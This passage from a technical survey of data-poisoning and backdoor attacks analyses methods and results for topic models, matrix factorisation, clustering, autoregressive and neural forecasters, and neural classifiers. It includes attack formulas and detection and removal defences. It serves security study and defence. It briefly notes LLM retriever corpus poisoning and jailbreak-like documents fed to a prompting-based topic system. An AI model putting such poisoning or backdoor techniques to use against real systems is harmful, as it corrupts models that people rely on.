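In their experiments, Mei and Zhu promoted the word "marijuana" to tenth place in a topic learned from 2,740 speeches in congressional debates by changing 0.08% of the words in the corpus. In another attack, they pushed "Iraq" down to twelfth place. A user who reads only the ten most probable words of each topic would see "marijuana" after the first attack and miss "Iraq" after the second. A user who reads twenty words would still see "Iraq".

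An attack that considers only word counts can leave sentences that no longer make sense, which a human reader would notice. Mei and Zhu also tested a version that accounts for parts of speech and another that works with whole sentences. They write that the sentence attack used a corpus called WISH, but in a table they label it CONG, the name for the congressional speeches, so it is unclear which corpus the result describes.

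Random changes to the corpus had little effect by comparison, but they are a weak baseline. *Topic Stability over Noisy Sources* (2015) adds different kinds of noise to two corpora and finds that LDA topics are very stable when words are deleted at random. The paper's tentative explanation is that random deletion hardly changes the relative frequency of a topic's most common words. Inserting words, or replacing them with words that sound similar, did more damage. Comparing the optimised attack with a simple heuristic, such as adding the chosen word to the documents where the topic is strongest, would be a harder test.

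Mei and Zhu designed the poison for variational inference, but it also transferred to LDA trained by Gibbs sampling, probably because both methods fit the same model to the same counts. This makes the result more useful, since an attacker often won't know which method a user has chosen. The Gibbs experiment relaxes only one part of the white-box assumption, however, because the attacker still needs the corpus to compute the shares and must be able to edit the documents that the gradient selects.

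### Later attacks on topic models happen at test time

Later attacks on LDA leave the trained topics alone and change the document that the model reads. *EvaLDA*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021, attacks Gibbs-sampled LDA by replacing a few words in one document, so that a chosen topic rises or falls in that document's mixture. The attacker knows the trained model. Running Gibbs sampling for every possible replacement would be too slow, so the attack uses a formula to estimate the weight of topic $k$:

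$$\theta_k \approx \frac1K\left(\frac{\sum_v n_v\hat\varphi_{kv}}{N}\right)^t,$$

where $K$ is the number of topics, $n_v$ is the count of word $v$ in the document, $N$ is the document's length and $t$ is the number of simulated rounds. The expression in brackets is the average probability of the document's words under the topic. The attacker scores each replacement separately and makes the best ones until the budget runs out. (The derivation leaves out the step that makes topic probabilities sum to 1, so the formula is better seen as a way of ranking replacements than as an estimate of the mixture.)

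Replacing 1% of the words in papers from the NIPS machine learning conference, which average 3,211 words, moved a topic from tenth place to between seventh and eighth on average. Most of this gain depends on a loose definition of a similar word. The average gain was 0.54 places with dictionary synonyms alone, compared with 2.60 for words that are close in an embedding space, where words used in similar contexts lie near each other. In one news story of 111 words, the attack replaced "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor". This raised the topic from tenth place to fourth and its probability from 0.02 to 0.13, but also changed the facts of the story.

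*EvaLDA* also gives a proof that the attack problem is NP-hard. But the proof treats the attacker's objective as if it could be any function of the chosen words, and doesn't construct an LDA model that produces the hard cases. It supports using a greedy method, but doesn't show that the problem is hard for LDA itself.

In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) applied the test-time attack to a realistic target, the LDA systems that some conferences use to match submissions with reviewers. These systems compare the topics of a submission with those of each reviewer's past papers. They simulated the matching for a security conference with 165 reviewers, using 32 real submissions. The attacker edits only their own paper, for example by swapping synonyms, adding generated text or hiding words in the file. With full access to the system, the attacker could remove any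 of the reviewers initially assigned. With only public information, and no access to the trained model or its training data, the attacker succeeded in up to 90% of attempts to select a reviewer and 81% of attempts to reject one. No comparable result exists for poisoning LDA, where Mei and Zhu's attacker can see the corpus.

Both papers say that gradient-based attacks don't work on LDA inference. This is reasonable for Gibbs sampling, which involves random draws, but less convincing for the reviewer system, which uses variational inference. Mei and Zhu had already differentiated the equations for variational inference during training.

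### Matrix factorisation

The closest later work on poisoning concerns non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a method related to LDA. NMF approximates a table $X$ of non-negative numbers by the product $WH$ of two much smaller tables. If the rows of $X$ are documents and the columns are word counts, the rows of $H$ act as topics. In *LaFA*, Vu, Nebgen and colleagues (2024) alter $X$ so that NMF produces the wrong factors. This counts as poisoning because NMF learns the factors from the altered table.

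Their attack again uses implicit differentiation. At the end of training, another update leaves the factors unchanged. If $J_y$ and $J_x$ are the derivatives of one update with respect to the factors $y$ and the data $x$, this condition gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = -(J_y - I)^{-1}J_x.$$

The attacker doesn't need to store the roughly 10,000 updates that led to the final model. Vu and colleagues keep the matrix inverse that Mei and Zhu avoided, which makes their method slow. On 471 small face images it took almost 300 seconds, compared with 76 for differentiating through all the updates, though it used less memory. On the MNIST digits it took nearly an hour and a half.

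On artificial data with three known features, changing the input by about 3% distorted the recovered features by 40%. The product $WH$ still fitted the data almost as well as before, with an error about the size of the added noise, so a user who checks only the fit would miss the attack. An earlier theorem rules out such a large distortion when the clean factorisation is unique and the noise is small enough, but 3% was evidently too much.

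These results provide little evidence about text because the real data sets were genomic data and images, with entries scaled to between 0 and 1. Vu and colleagues' attack can spread tiny changes over the whole table without having to round them to whole word counts.

### Newer topic models and the clustering step

There appears to be no published poisoning attack on a neural, embedding-based or federated topic model (one trained across several parties' data), although very recent work could be an exception. The survey by Cinà and colleagues lists clustering and natural language processing among other poisoned domains, but not topic models. The term "corpus poisoning" can mislead here because it usually refers to search. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), for example, the attacker adds 10 or 50 documents to a collection of millions and succeeds if one of them is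 among the top 20 results for a query. The added documents change what the search system can find, but not the model that ranks the results.

Some newer methods leave little to poison in the usual sense because they don't train a model on the documents. *TopicGPT* (2023) describes a system that prompts a language model to name the topics in a sample of documents. A malicious document in that sample would be closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning. The paper's stability tests change the prompts, the document order and the sample, but involve no attacker.

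BERTopic, a widely used embedding-based method, has a step for which poisoning attacks exist. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) applies BERTopic to 38,961 transcripts of people trying to provoke harmful answers from a language model. A neural network turns each transcript into a list of numbers, called an embedding. UMAP then reduces each embedding to five coordinates, and HDBSCAN groups nearby points into clusters. BERTopic treats each cluster as a topic and picks words typical of it.

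HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of points and leaves isolated ones unassigned. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) poisons it with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The attacker controls a small share of the points, and the algorithm starts with a set of candidate changes to them. It scores each candidate by how much it alters the clustering, with a penalty for every coordinate changed. It then combines and randomly modifies the better candidates, often moving points towards a neighbouring cluster so that the two clusters merge. Running HDBSCAN for every candidate would be slow, so Sonic uses a surrogate that updates only the points that moved. On MNIST, with 1% of the points under the attacker's control, Sonic was 27 times faster than attacking HDBSCAN directly and did similar damage.

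One test used about 2,300 messages on four subjects from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The attacker moved baseball messages towards those on Christianity. Villani and colleagues measured damage with a score that is 1 if the clusters stay the same and about 0 if the old and new clusters match no better than chance. The score for HDBSCAN fell to 0.68 when the attacker controlled 5% of the messages and could make small changes, and to 0.49 with 10% of the messages and larger changes.

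How well the poison transferred depended on the clustering method. In the stronger attack on the newsgroups, Ward's method, which merges clusters to keep them compact, still scored 0.93. Single linkage, which joins clusters through their two closest points, scored only about 0.2 under both the stronger and the weaker attack. Either the weaker attack's smaller budget was enough to ruin its clusters, or it had found little structure even without poisoning.

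Villani and colleagues trace attacks on clustering back to 2008. Later work attacked single-linkage clustering in 2013, complete linkage in 2014 and DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN, in 2015. The DBSCAN attack built bridges of points between clusters. Ramirez and colleagues note that early attacks required the attacker to know the data, the features and the clustering model. Work published in 2020 and 2022 relaxed these requirements, and the 2022 attack needs no knowledge of the algorithm or its settings. Sonic gains speed by again assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm.

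If such an attack merged two clusters in BERTopic, the user would presumably see one mixed topic instead of two. This is an inference, because Villani and colleagues measured clusters, not topic words. They also added their changes after the messages had been converted to embeddings and reduced with UMAP to 150 coordinates instead of five. A real attacker would have to write messages that end up at the required positions, even though UMAP would recompute every message's position from the altered collection. The relaxation for LDA includes a method for converting the result back to whole words, but Sonic has no similar step for turning coordinates into text.

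## How is an autoregressive forecaster poisoned?

A forecast depends on the coefficients that the forecaster learned in training and on the recent values fed into it. Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes a test-time attack, which alters only the recent values fed to a "fixed, known model". *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) calls the 2016 attack "deployment-time" and sets out a poisoning attack, which changes the coefficients. The 2019 paper is therefore the correct citation for the claim that autoregressive models have been poisoned.

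### Misreporting recent values

The test-time attack is still worth working through because its mathematics is simple and later attacks build on the same ideas. The running example in the 2016 paper is a forecaster of order 2, which predicts each value from the previous two, with a weight of 0.5 on the most recent and −0.6 on the one before it. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.4$. The forecaster then uses 0.4 as Wednesday's value and forecasts −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. If an attacker reports 3 for Tuesday instead of 2, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215, so one false value raises Wednesday's forecast and lowers Thursday's and Friday's.

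Since the model is linear, the effects of separate alterations simply add up. If the attacker adds $\delta_1$ to Monday's value and $\delta_2$ to Tuesday's, the three forecasts are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -1 \\ -0.74 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.35 \\ 0.21 & -0.475 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Write $f$ for the honest forecasts, $M$ for the matrix, $t$ for the forecasts that the attacker wants, and $W$ for a matrix of weights showing how much the attacker cares about each day. The attacker wants the weighted squared distance between $f + M\delta$ and $t$ to be as small as possible. Leaving out constants, this is

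$$\min_\delta \; \tfrac12 \delta^\top Q\, \delta + c^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad G\delta \le h, \qquad Q = M^\top W M, \quad c = M^\top W (f - t).$$

This is a convex quadratic programme, so a standard solver finds the globally optimal attack, whereas the gradient attacks on support vector machines may stop at a local optimum.

The inequality $G\delta \le h$ expresses the attacker's limits. Alfeld and colleagues give two examples. Someone who uses a botnet to inflate a website's traffic can add only so many false visits per day and can't remove real ones. A trader with a store of some commodity can inflate past figures until the store runs out. In a third example, a paper mill manipulates forecasts of electricity demand by changing its own consumption. The mill has no fixed limit but pays for every change, so the attacker adds a cost $\lambda\delta^\top H\delta$ to the objective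 and drops the constraints. The best attack is then $\delta = -(Q + 2\lambda H)^{-1}c$.

Even in the small example, limits on the alterations can keep the attacker from reaching its target. Suppose the attacker cares only about Friday's forecast, wants it to be 0 instead of −0.74, and can alter each day's value by at most 1. The best option is to swap the two values, reporting 2 for Monday and 1 for Tuesday, which brings the forecast to −0.055. If the two alterations together may not exceed 1, the best option is to alter only Tuesday's value, again reporting 1, which brings the forecast to −0.265.

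Some targets are impossible to reach with any budget. The attacker controls two numbers and so can set two forecasts to any values, but the model then determines the third. If the forecasts are 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, Friday's has to be 4.4. Even those first two forecasts would require reporting about −14.9 for Monday and −15.8 for Tuesday, which nobody would believe if the usual values are around 1 or 2.

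To test the attack on real data, Alfeld and colleagues fitted an order-5 model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecasts for the fifth and tenth days to be 0.15 above the average price, and another wanted them 0.15 below. Both could only raise past values, by no more than 0.1 in total. The attacker pushing the forecast up came very close to the best result that any alteration could produce. The other attacker hit the target for the tenth day but largely missed the one for the fifth, which an attacker without those limits could have reached.

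Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. One tries 100 random alterations and keeps the best. The other alters one value at a time, starting with the most recent. Across 1,000 randomly drawn models, both did much worse than the optimal attack. But on four models examined more closely, with 1,000 targets each, they found it unclear whether optimising brought significant gains, so a simpler attack may do nearly as well against some forecasters.

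### Published forecasts can reveal the model

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the coefficients. For a linear forecaster this assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because a short run of forecasts may be enough to work them out. Suppose an outsider sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2. The forecasts for Thursday and Friday give two equations:

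$$0.4\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2 = -1, \qquad -\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2 = -0.74.$$

The only solution is $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = -0.6$. Wednesday's forecast then also gives Monday's value. A black-box attacker can become a white-box one by reading what the forecaster publishes. This requires a linear model and exact forecasts. Rounding would introduce errors, and a neural forecaster has far too many parameters for this method.

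### Acting day by day

Alfeld and colleagues let the attacker see the whole recent history before altering any of it, which fits someone falsifying old accounts. An attacker who interferes with a live series has to act each day without knowing what comes next. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a path. Their attacker changes the state of the environment itself, and the forecaster reports honestly on what it observes. The attacker wants the forecasts to follow a target path at the lowest cost. With a push $u_t$ on day $t$, a forecast $\hat y_t$ and a target $y^*_t$, a simple version of the objective is

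$$\sum_t (\hat y_t - y^*_t)^2 + \lambda u_t^2.$$

If an attacker changes the quantity being forecast, the effect can carry over to later days. Suppose the quantity starts at 0 and halves every day, and the forecaster correctly predicts that tomorrow's value will be half of today's. To keep the forecast at 1, the forecaster's input has to be 2 every day. An attacker who falsifies the reports must add 2 every day, because the true value stays at 0. An attacker who changes the quantity itself adds 2 on the first day and only 1 on each later day, because half of the previous day's value remains.

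When the environment and the forecaster are both linear and the costs are quadratic, a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, finds the best pushes by working backwards from the last day. In the same example, suppose the attack lasts two days and $\lambda = 0.25$. If the quantity would be $x$ on the second day without a push that day, the best second push is $1 - x/2$. The attacker can then work out the best first push, which is about 1.18. An attacker who considered only the first day would push by 1. The best first push is larger because part of its effect carries over to the second day.

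For nonlinear models, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control, in which the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the resulting state. Their black-box attacker doesn't know the models, so it estimates them from observed behaviour (system identification) before using the same controller. These are test-time attacks too. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes another, showing that small changes to the input can mislead neural forecasters used for stock trading and for predicting electricity consumption.

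### Corrupting the series before training

In the training-time attack, the attacker changes the past values the forecaster learns from. The motivating example in the 2019 paper is a company owner negotiating the company's sale. The buyer fits a model to past quarterly profits to forecast future ones. The owner can move sales or large purchases from one quarter to another, possibly without breaking the law, so that the buyer's model forecasts growth.

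This is harder to optimise than an ordinary attack on regression because of how a forecaster prepares its data. To fit a model of order 2 to the series $a, b, c, d, e, f$, the learner builds a table in which each row holds a value to predict, followed by the two values before it:

$$D = [\,y \mid X\,] = \left[\begin{array}{c|cc} f & e & d \\ e & d & c \\ d & c & b \\ c & b & a \end{array}\right].$$

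Each value repeats along a diagonal, which makes this a Hankel matrix. Changing $c$ changes three of the four rows, because $c$ is the target in the last row and a feature in the two rows above it.

Alfeld and colleagues handle this with the chain rule. Their attacker wants the trained coefficients $\theta$ to be close to some target coefficients $\theta^*$, and measures failure by half the squared distance between them. If $\delta$ is the vector of changes to the series, the gradient is

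$$\nabla_\delta A = (\theta - \theta^*)^\top \; \nabla_D\, \theta \;\; \nabla_\delta D.$$

The last factor contains only zeros and ones and records where each value of the series appears in the table. The middle factor describes how the trained coefficients respond to changes in the table, and comes from the same implicit differentiation as in the attacks on support vector machines. For least squares, small changes $dy$ and $dX$ move the coefficients by

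$$d\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}\left[ X^\top (dy - dX\,\theta) + dX^\top (y - X\theta) \right].$$

The attacker then takes gradient steps within the budget, as before. If the learner also processes the data in another way, such as by adding a column of ones for an intercept, the attacker multiplies in another matrix to account for this.

A short series shows how the two roles of a value interact. The series 8, 4, 2, 1 halves at each step, and a model of order 1 without an intercept learns the coefficient

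$$\theta = \frac{8\cdot4 + 4\cdot2 + 2\cdot1}{8^2 + 4^2 + 2^2} = \frac{42}{84} = 0.5.$$

If the attacker raises the 4 slightly, its role as the target following the 8 raises the coefficient by $8/84$ per unit, and its role as the feature preceding the 2 lowers the coefficient by $2/84$ per unit. An attacker who considered only its role as a target would overestimate the effect by a third. Replacing the 4 with a 5 gives a coefficient of about 0.56, and no replacement can bring it above about 0.62, because the square of the new value appears in the denominator. The last value in the series is only a target, so the coefficient rises without limit as the attacker raises that value. If the final 1 becomes 22, the coefficient reaches 1 and the forecaster no longer predicts any decline.

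Poisoning an autoregressive forecaster differs from earlier attacks on regression because the attacker can't set the feature and the target separately. In a time series, the same number serves as both. Alfeld and colleagues write that earlier attacks changed features or targets but never both, although the attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning* optimises the two together.

They tested the attack on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, with models of order 7. They chose target coefficients at three distances from those learned on clean data, and limited the total size of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). The table gives the attacker's average remaining loss:

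| Size of change allowed | Target at distance 1.294 | Target at distance 1.399 | Target at distance 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2.0 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

These figures are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the loss for the nearest targets should be about 0.84 before any attack, which is half the square of 1.294. A change of size 0.25 would then more than halve the loss, while a change eight times as large would remove only another quarter. Extrapolating the column to a budget of zero suggests a starting loss nearer 0.42, in which case the smallest attack achieved very little. The paper reports no result for a budget of zero to settle this. The table shows that larger budgets help and that more distant targets are harder to reach, but it is weak evidence that tiny changes can shift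 a model a long way. The series were also all artificial; the natural-gas experiment used real prices, but it tested the test-time attack.

### Backdoors in neural forecasters

Neural forecasters often predict many series at once, such as readings from hundreds of road sensors. They learn from sliding windows, for example with 12 past steps as the input and the next 12 as the correct answer. The input and the answer come from the same series, so an attacker who can edit the data can change both. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this in *BACKTIME*, which they believe is the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting. The attacker writes a short trigger into the series and a chosen target pattern straight after it, so that a model trained on the data learns to predict the pattern whenever the trigger appears.

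The attacker first chooses which time points to poison. Lin and colleagues sorted the time points in a traffic data set by how badly a clean model predicted them, and then poisoned one tenth of them at a time. The backdoor was most effective at the time points the clean model had predicted worst. Their attacker therefore trains a surrogate forecaster and poisons the 3% of time points with the highest errors, in 30% of the variables.

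A second network, the trigger generator, generates the trigger from the six steps before it and a graph of which variables behave alike. The graph is included because a trigger that works on one sensor will probably work on similar ones. The network can't use later values, since an attacker who wants to set off the backdoor in live data won't have them yet. The trigger lasts four steps and the target pattern lasts seven. The attacker adds both to the last clean value before the trigger, keeping the trigger within 0.2 standard deviations of that value and the pattern within 0.4.

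The attacker then alternates between training the surrogate on the poisoned data and adjusting the generator so that the surrogate predicts the pattern. This approximately solves the bilevel problem. A window may contain only part of the poison, so the attack loss excludes windows without the full trigger and gives more weight to those that show more of the pattern. Another term pushes the trigger's values toward a sum of zero over time, which makes the trigger look like ordinary noise.

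The attack may change more than 3% of the data, because each poisoned time point brings 11 altered steps with it. If these stretches never overlapped, the attack would rewrite about a third of the steps in the chosen variables, or 10% of all the values in the training set. The true share is probably lower, because hard-to-predict moments tend to cluster, which makes the stretches overlap.

Lin and colleagues measured the average distance between the forecast and the target pattern, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each figure in the table is an average over three forecasting models, in the data set's own units. One baseline uses a fixed random trigger. The others either run a forecaster backwards from the pattern to find a trigger or copy real data that came before something resembling the pattern.

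| Data set | Clean model | Random trigger | Better of the other two baselines | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 40.66 | 34.69 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the attack halves the distance between the forecast and the planted pattern, while the error on clean inputs rises only from 17.27 to 18.23. But a random trigger achieves three quarters of the reduction in distance, so most of the effect comes from planting any trigger with the pattern, and the elaborate generator adds the rest. Lin and colleagues evaluated the clean models on inputs without a trigger, so the first column isn't a perfect comparison.

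The BackTime paper states that its attack beat every baseline on PEMS04 with every model, but its own results contradict this. On average, BackTime tied with the backwards forecaster. With FEDformer, the surrogate model, a random trigger came much closer to the pattern (16.67) than BackTime did (25.92). FEDformer's error on ordinary PEMS04 inputs was 28.83 when trained on clean data and 17.95 when trained on data with random triggers. Poison shouldn't improve a forecaster by that much, so training runs may vary a lot, and small differences between attacks may mean little.

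### Delayed patterns

BackTime's pattern has to start right after the trigger, at the same moment in every affected variable. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an attack called TDBA, which gives each variable its own delay. TDBA passes the intended starting point to the trigger generator as a smooth bump centred on that step, so the trigger encodes when the pattern should appear. Removing the bump increased the distance to the target pattern by 81% for one version of the attack and 94% for the other.

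The injection rates are the same as BackTime's. The attacker can read and edit the training data but doesn't know which model the victim will train. Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it is grey-box by the definitions used here. They design the triggers on FEDformer and test them on that model and two others.

On the weather data, the average distance to the pattern was 3.48 for the better version of TDBA and 23.22 for BackTime. The test put BackTime at a disadvantage because it used random delays that differed between variables, while each BackTime generator had learned a single fixed delay. Copying real data that preceded a similar pattern, without a trained generator, gave 7.39. On PEMS03, the same method scored 18.61, not far behind TDBA's best of 17.21.

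The delays are also short. With a forecast of 12 steps and a pattern of seven, the pattern can start at only six positions. A step in the traffic data is five minutes, so the longest possible delay is 25 minutes. The experiments therefore don't test delays as long as those in the scenario Liu and colleagues use to motivate the attack, where false congestion appears on a highway an hour after the trigger and around metro stations two and a half hours after it.

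### Longer forecasts

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the forecast to as many as 720 steps in *BadTime*, but they also give the attacker much more power. The attacker is an outside company that the victim gives its data and model design to for training. It can change the training procedure as well as the data, so BadTime goes beyond data poisoning.

Over a long forecast a short trigger tends to lose its influence, and the poison makes up a tiny part of what the model sees. BadTime has several ways of dealing with this:

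- It poisons a mixture of windows whose real continuation already resembles the target pattern and windows whose continuation looks very different. Using only one kind would let the model link the pattern to other features of those windows instead of the trigger.
- It splits the trigger across the variables that most influence the target variable, and places each piece at the delay where that influence appears strongest.
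- It takes the initial trigger from real data and then improves it while the model trains.
- It computes the loss on the target pattern separately, so the attacker can give it extra weight however rare the poison is. This step requires control of the training procedure.

By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training windows and changes 28 values in each (14 steps in each of two variables). Across seven data sets and six models, the average distance between 96-step forecasts and the target was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. (The scale differs from that of the traffic results above.) Clean models, trained without the pattern, averaged about 0.72, so BackTime barely worked in this setting. BadTime's error on clean inputs was less than 1% higher than that of the clean models.

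In a test with one model and one data set, the distance at 720 steps was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model. The pattern covers only the first 55% of the forecast, so the attacker controls about 396 steps.

Xiang and colleagues removed BadTime's components one at a time, and each removal raised the distance by between 31% and 89%. On the data set they used for this, even the worst case would be about 0.59, well below BackTime's 0.750, which suggests that the separate loss doesn't fully explain BadTime's advantage. But the attacker still ran the training in these variants, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from better poison, or how well the same poison would work for an attacker who can only edit data.

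A more basic gap in the evidence for all three attacks is that the papers' main comparisons don't include a test-time attack of the same size on a clean model, so it is unclear how much the poisoning adds. Like other backdoor attacks, these three require access to the deployed model's inputs, for instance through tampered sensors, and someone with that access could try a test-time attack without poisoning anything. A backdoor may still be worth the trouble, because the attacker can prepare it without knowing the final model and can trigger it with a small change.

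### Detecting and removing the backdoor

People find it hard to spot a strange stretch in a time series, so these papers use anomaly detectors to judge how well the poison is hidden. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Lin and colleagues report scores between 0.50 and 0.65 for BackTime. Xiang and colleagues used the same two detectors and found BackTime easier to detect, with average scores of 0.60 to 0.80 on three electricity data sets. Their version of the attack used a much longer target pattern, which may explain the difference. Scores for BadTime's triggered inputs averaged between 0.44 and 0.63. The detectors usually did much better on a crude shift of three standard deviations in the same positions, so they weren't simply weak.

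Xiang and colleagues also tested whether a victim could remove BadTime from a finished model. Pruning deletes the 90% of channels in the model's last block that are least active on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor sits there. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, and fine-pruning does both. The table shows how far each defence moved the model back towards the behaviour of a clean one, as a percentage, when the defender used 5% or 50% of the training data:

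| Data set | Pruning, 50% | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 50% | Fine-pruning, 5% | Fine-pruning, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| ETTm1 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 85.7 | 53.5 | 98.2 |
| Weather | 12.0 | 19.5 | 94.5 | 20.5 | 62.0 |

Pruning removed little of the backdoor, probably because the trigger resembles real data and passes through the same channels. Fine-tuning on half of the data removed most of it, but this requires the victim to redo much of the training that it paid someone else to do. The error on clean inputs hardly changed in any test, so the victim couldn't use it to tell whether the defence had worked.

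These defences suit BadTime's victim, who still has the original clean data. With BackTime or TDBA, the poison is in the victim's data set, so fine-tuning on that data could reinforce the backdoor unless the victim first finds and removes the altered stretches. The detection results suggest this would be difficult.

### Pretrained forecasters

Some newer forecasters are pretrained on large collections of series, and users apply them to their own data with little or no further training. Poison in one public source could reach many users, though it would be a much smaller part of the training data than in any experiment described here. Xiang and colleagues list ten backdoor attacks on time-series models, and only BackTime, TDBA and BadTime target forecasting. In all three, the victim's model learns from the particular data set that the attacker has poisoned. The closest attack on a pretrained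 model is BackTransfer, which plants a backdoor in a time-series classifier and uses triangular waves as triggers. The backdoor carries over when someone adapts the model to a new task. BackTransfer changes class labels, so it doesn't show whether a false forecast would survive the same process.

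## How can poison lower a neural network's overall accuracy?

In tests on standard image collections, adding 3% poison to the training data usually lowers a neural network's accuracy by a few percentage points, and by up to about 14 with the strongest method. An attacker who can slightly alter every training image can reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

### Why the method for support vector machines fails

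The attack on support vector machines relies on implicit differentiation, which treats the trained model as a function of the data. For a neural network, the data don't determine a single trained model. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same predictions. Many networks also use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves the predictions unchanged. Unless training penalises large weights, the loss is flat in that direction and the matrix of second derivatives has no inverse.

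The size of the matrix and the need to train almost to the exact optimum are also bigger problems for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network, which scans images with local filters, and even that had over 450,000 parameters. Developers usually stop training a network too early for the formula to be accurate.

### Differentiating through the training steps

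Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues applied to poisoning in 2017, replaces the fully trained model with the model after a fixed number of training steps. If each step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, the effect of a poison item $x$ builds up as

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dx} = \left(I - \eta\nabla^2_\theta L\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{dx} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

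The first term carries forward the poison's effect on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current step. This works whether or not training has converged.

In the least-squares example from the first section, the formula can get close to the exact gradient within a few training steps. With the poison at $(2,-2)$, the exact gradient is a fall in slope of about 0.27 for each unit the poison moves to the right. Starting from a slope of zero, with a step size of 0.1 on half the squared error, the formula gives 0.20 after one training step, 0.26 after two and 0.27 after three. With a step size of 0.01, it gives only 0.04 after two steps, so an attacker who simulates too little training can badly underestimate the effect of moving the poison.

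Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory for a large network, so the attacker starts from the final weights and undoes the updates one by one, adding up the poison's effect along the way. In the published pseudocode, the attacker undoes each update using the gradient at the weights after the update instead of before it, so for plain gradient descent the reversal is approximate. In the example, going back one step from a slope of 0.11 gives 0.109, but the true earlier value was 0.1.

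The first experiments gave mixed results on how much poison raises a network's error. When an attacker controlled 15% of a spam filter's 100 training examples, error rose to as much as 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons and 30% for linear models. On malware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. But when Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poison points to 1,000 images of three digits, a convolutional network's error barely changed, while logistic regression's rose from 2% to 4.3%.

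Lu, Kamath and Yu later repeated the attack on the full MNIST digits for *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. With 3% poison, a convolutional network lost 0.09 percentage points of accuracy, and designing the poison one point at a time took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. They found that back-gradient poisoning and the attack on support vector machines did less damage as the training set grew, even when the share of poison stayed at 3%. This supports the suspicion that the early experiments on 100 images exaggerated the threat.

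### The attacker and the learner as two players

Lu, Kamath and Yu's 2022 attack designs all the poisoned images together. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels. The generator first learns to reproduce its input, so that the poison will look like ordinary data. The attacker then alternates between updating the generator for one step and training a copy of the victim's classifier for 20 steps on the clean data plus the current poison.

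The attacker computes each step with the same gradient formula as the attacks on convex learners, but at the classifier's current weights. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, makes this possible without building or inverting the big matrix. The weights aren't at an exact optimum, so this gradient is approximate too. But the running time no longer depends on the number of poison points, and the attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours instead of 2,153. The attacker still needs to know the training data, the model and the training procedure.

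Lu, Kamath and Yu also tried a simpler version that just maximises the victim's training loss. This slightly raised the convolutional network's accuracy. An attacker can increase the training loss by making the poison hard to fit, which doesn't have to harm predictions on clean images.

### Choosing the damaged model first

A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approached the problem from the other end. The attacker first makes a damaged model by changing the clean model's weights directly, and then looks for poison that would make training stop at those weights. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the average gradients of the clean data and the poison at the damaged model, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poison points per clean point. Training can stop there if

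$$g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0.$$

The attack, called Gradient Canceling, adjusts the poisoned images to bring this sum as close to zero as possible. Because the target is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain anything while designing the poison.

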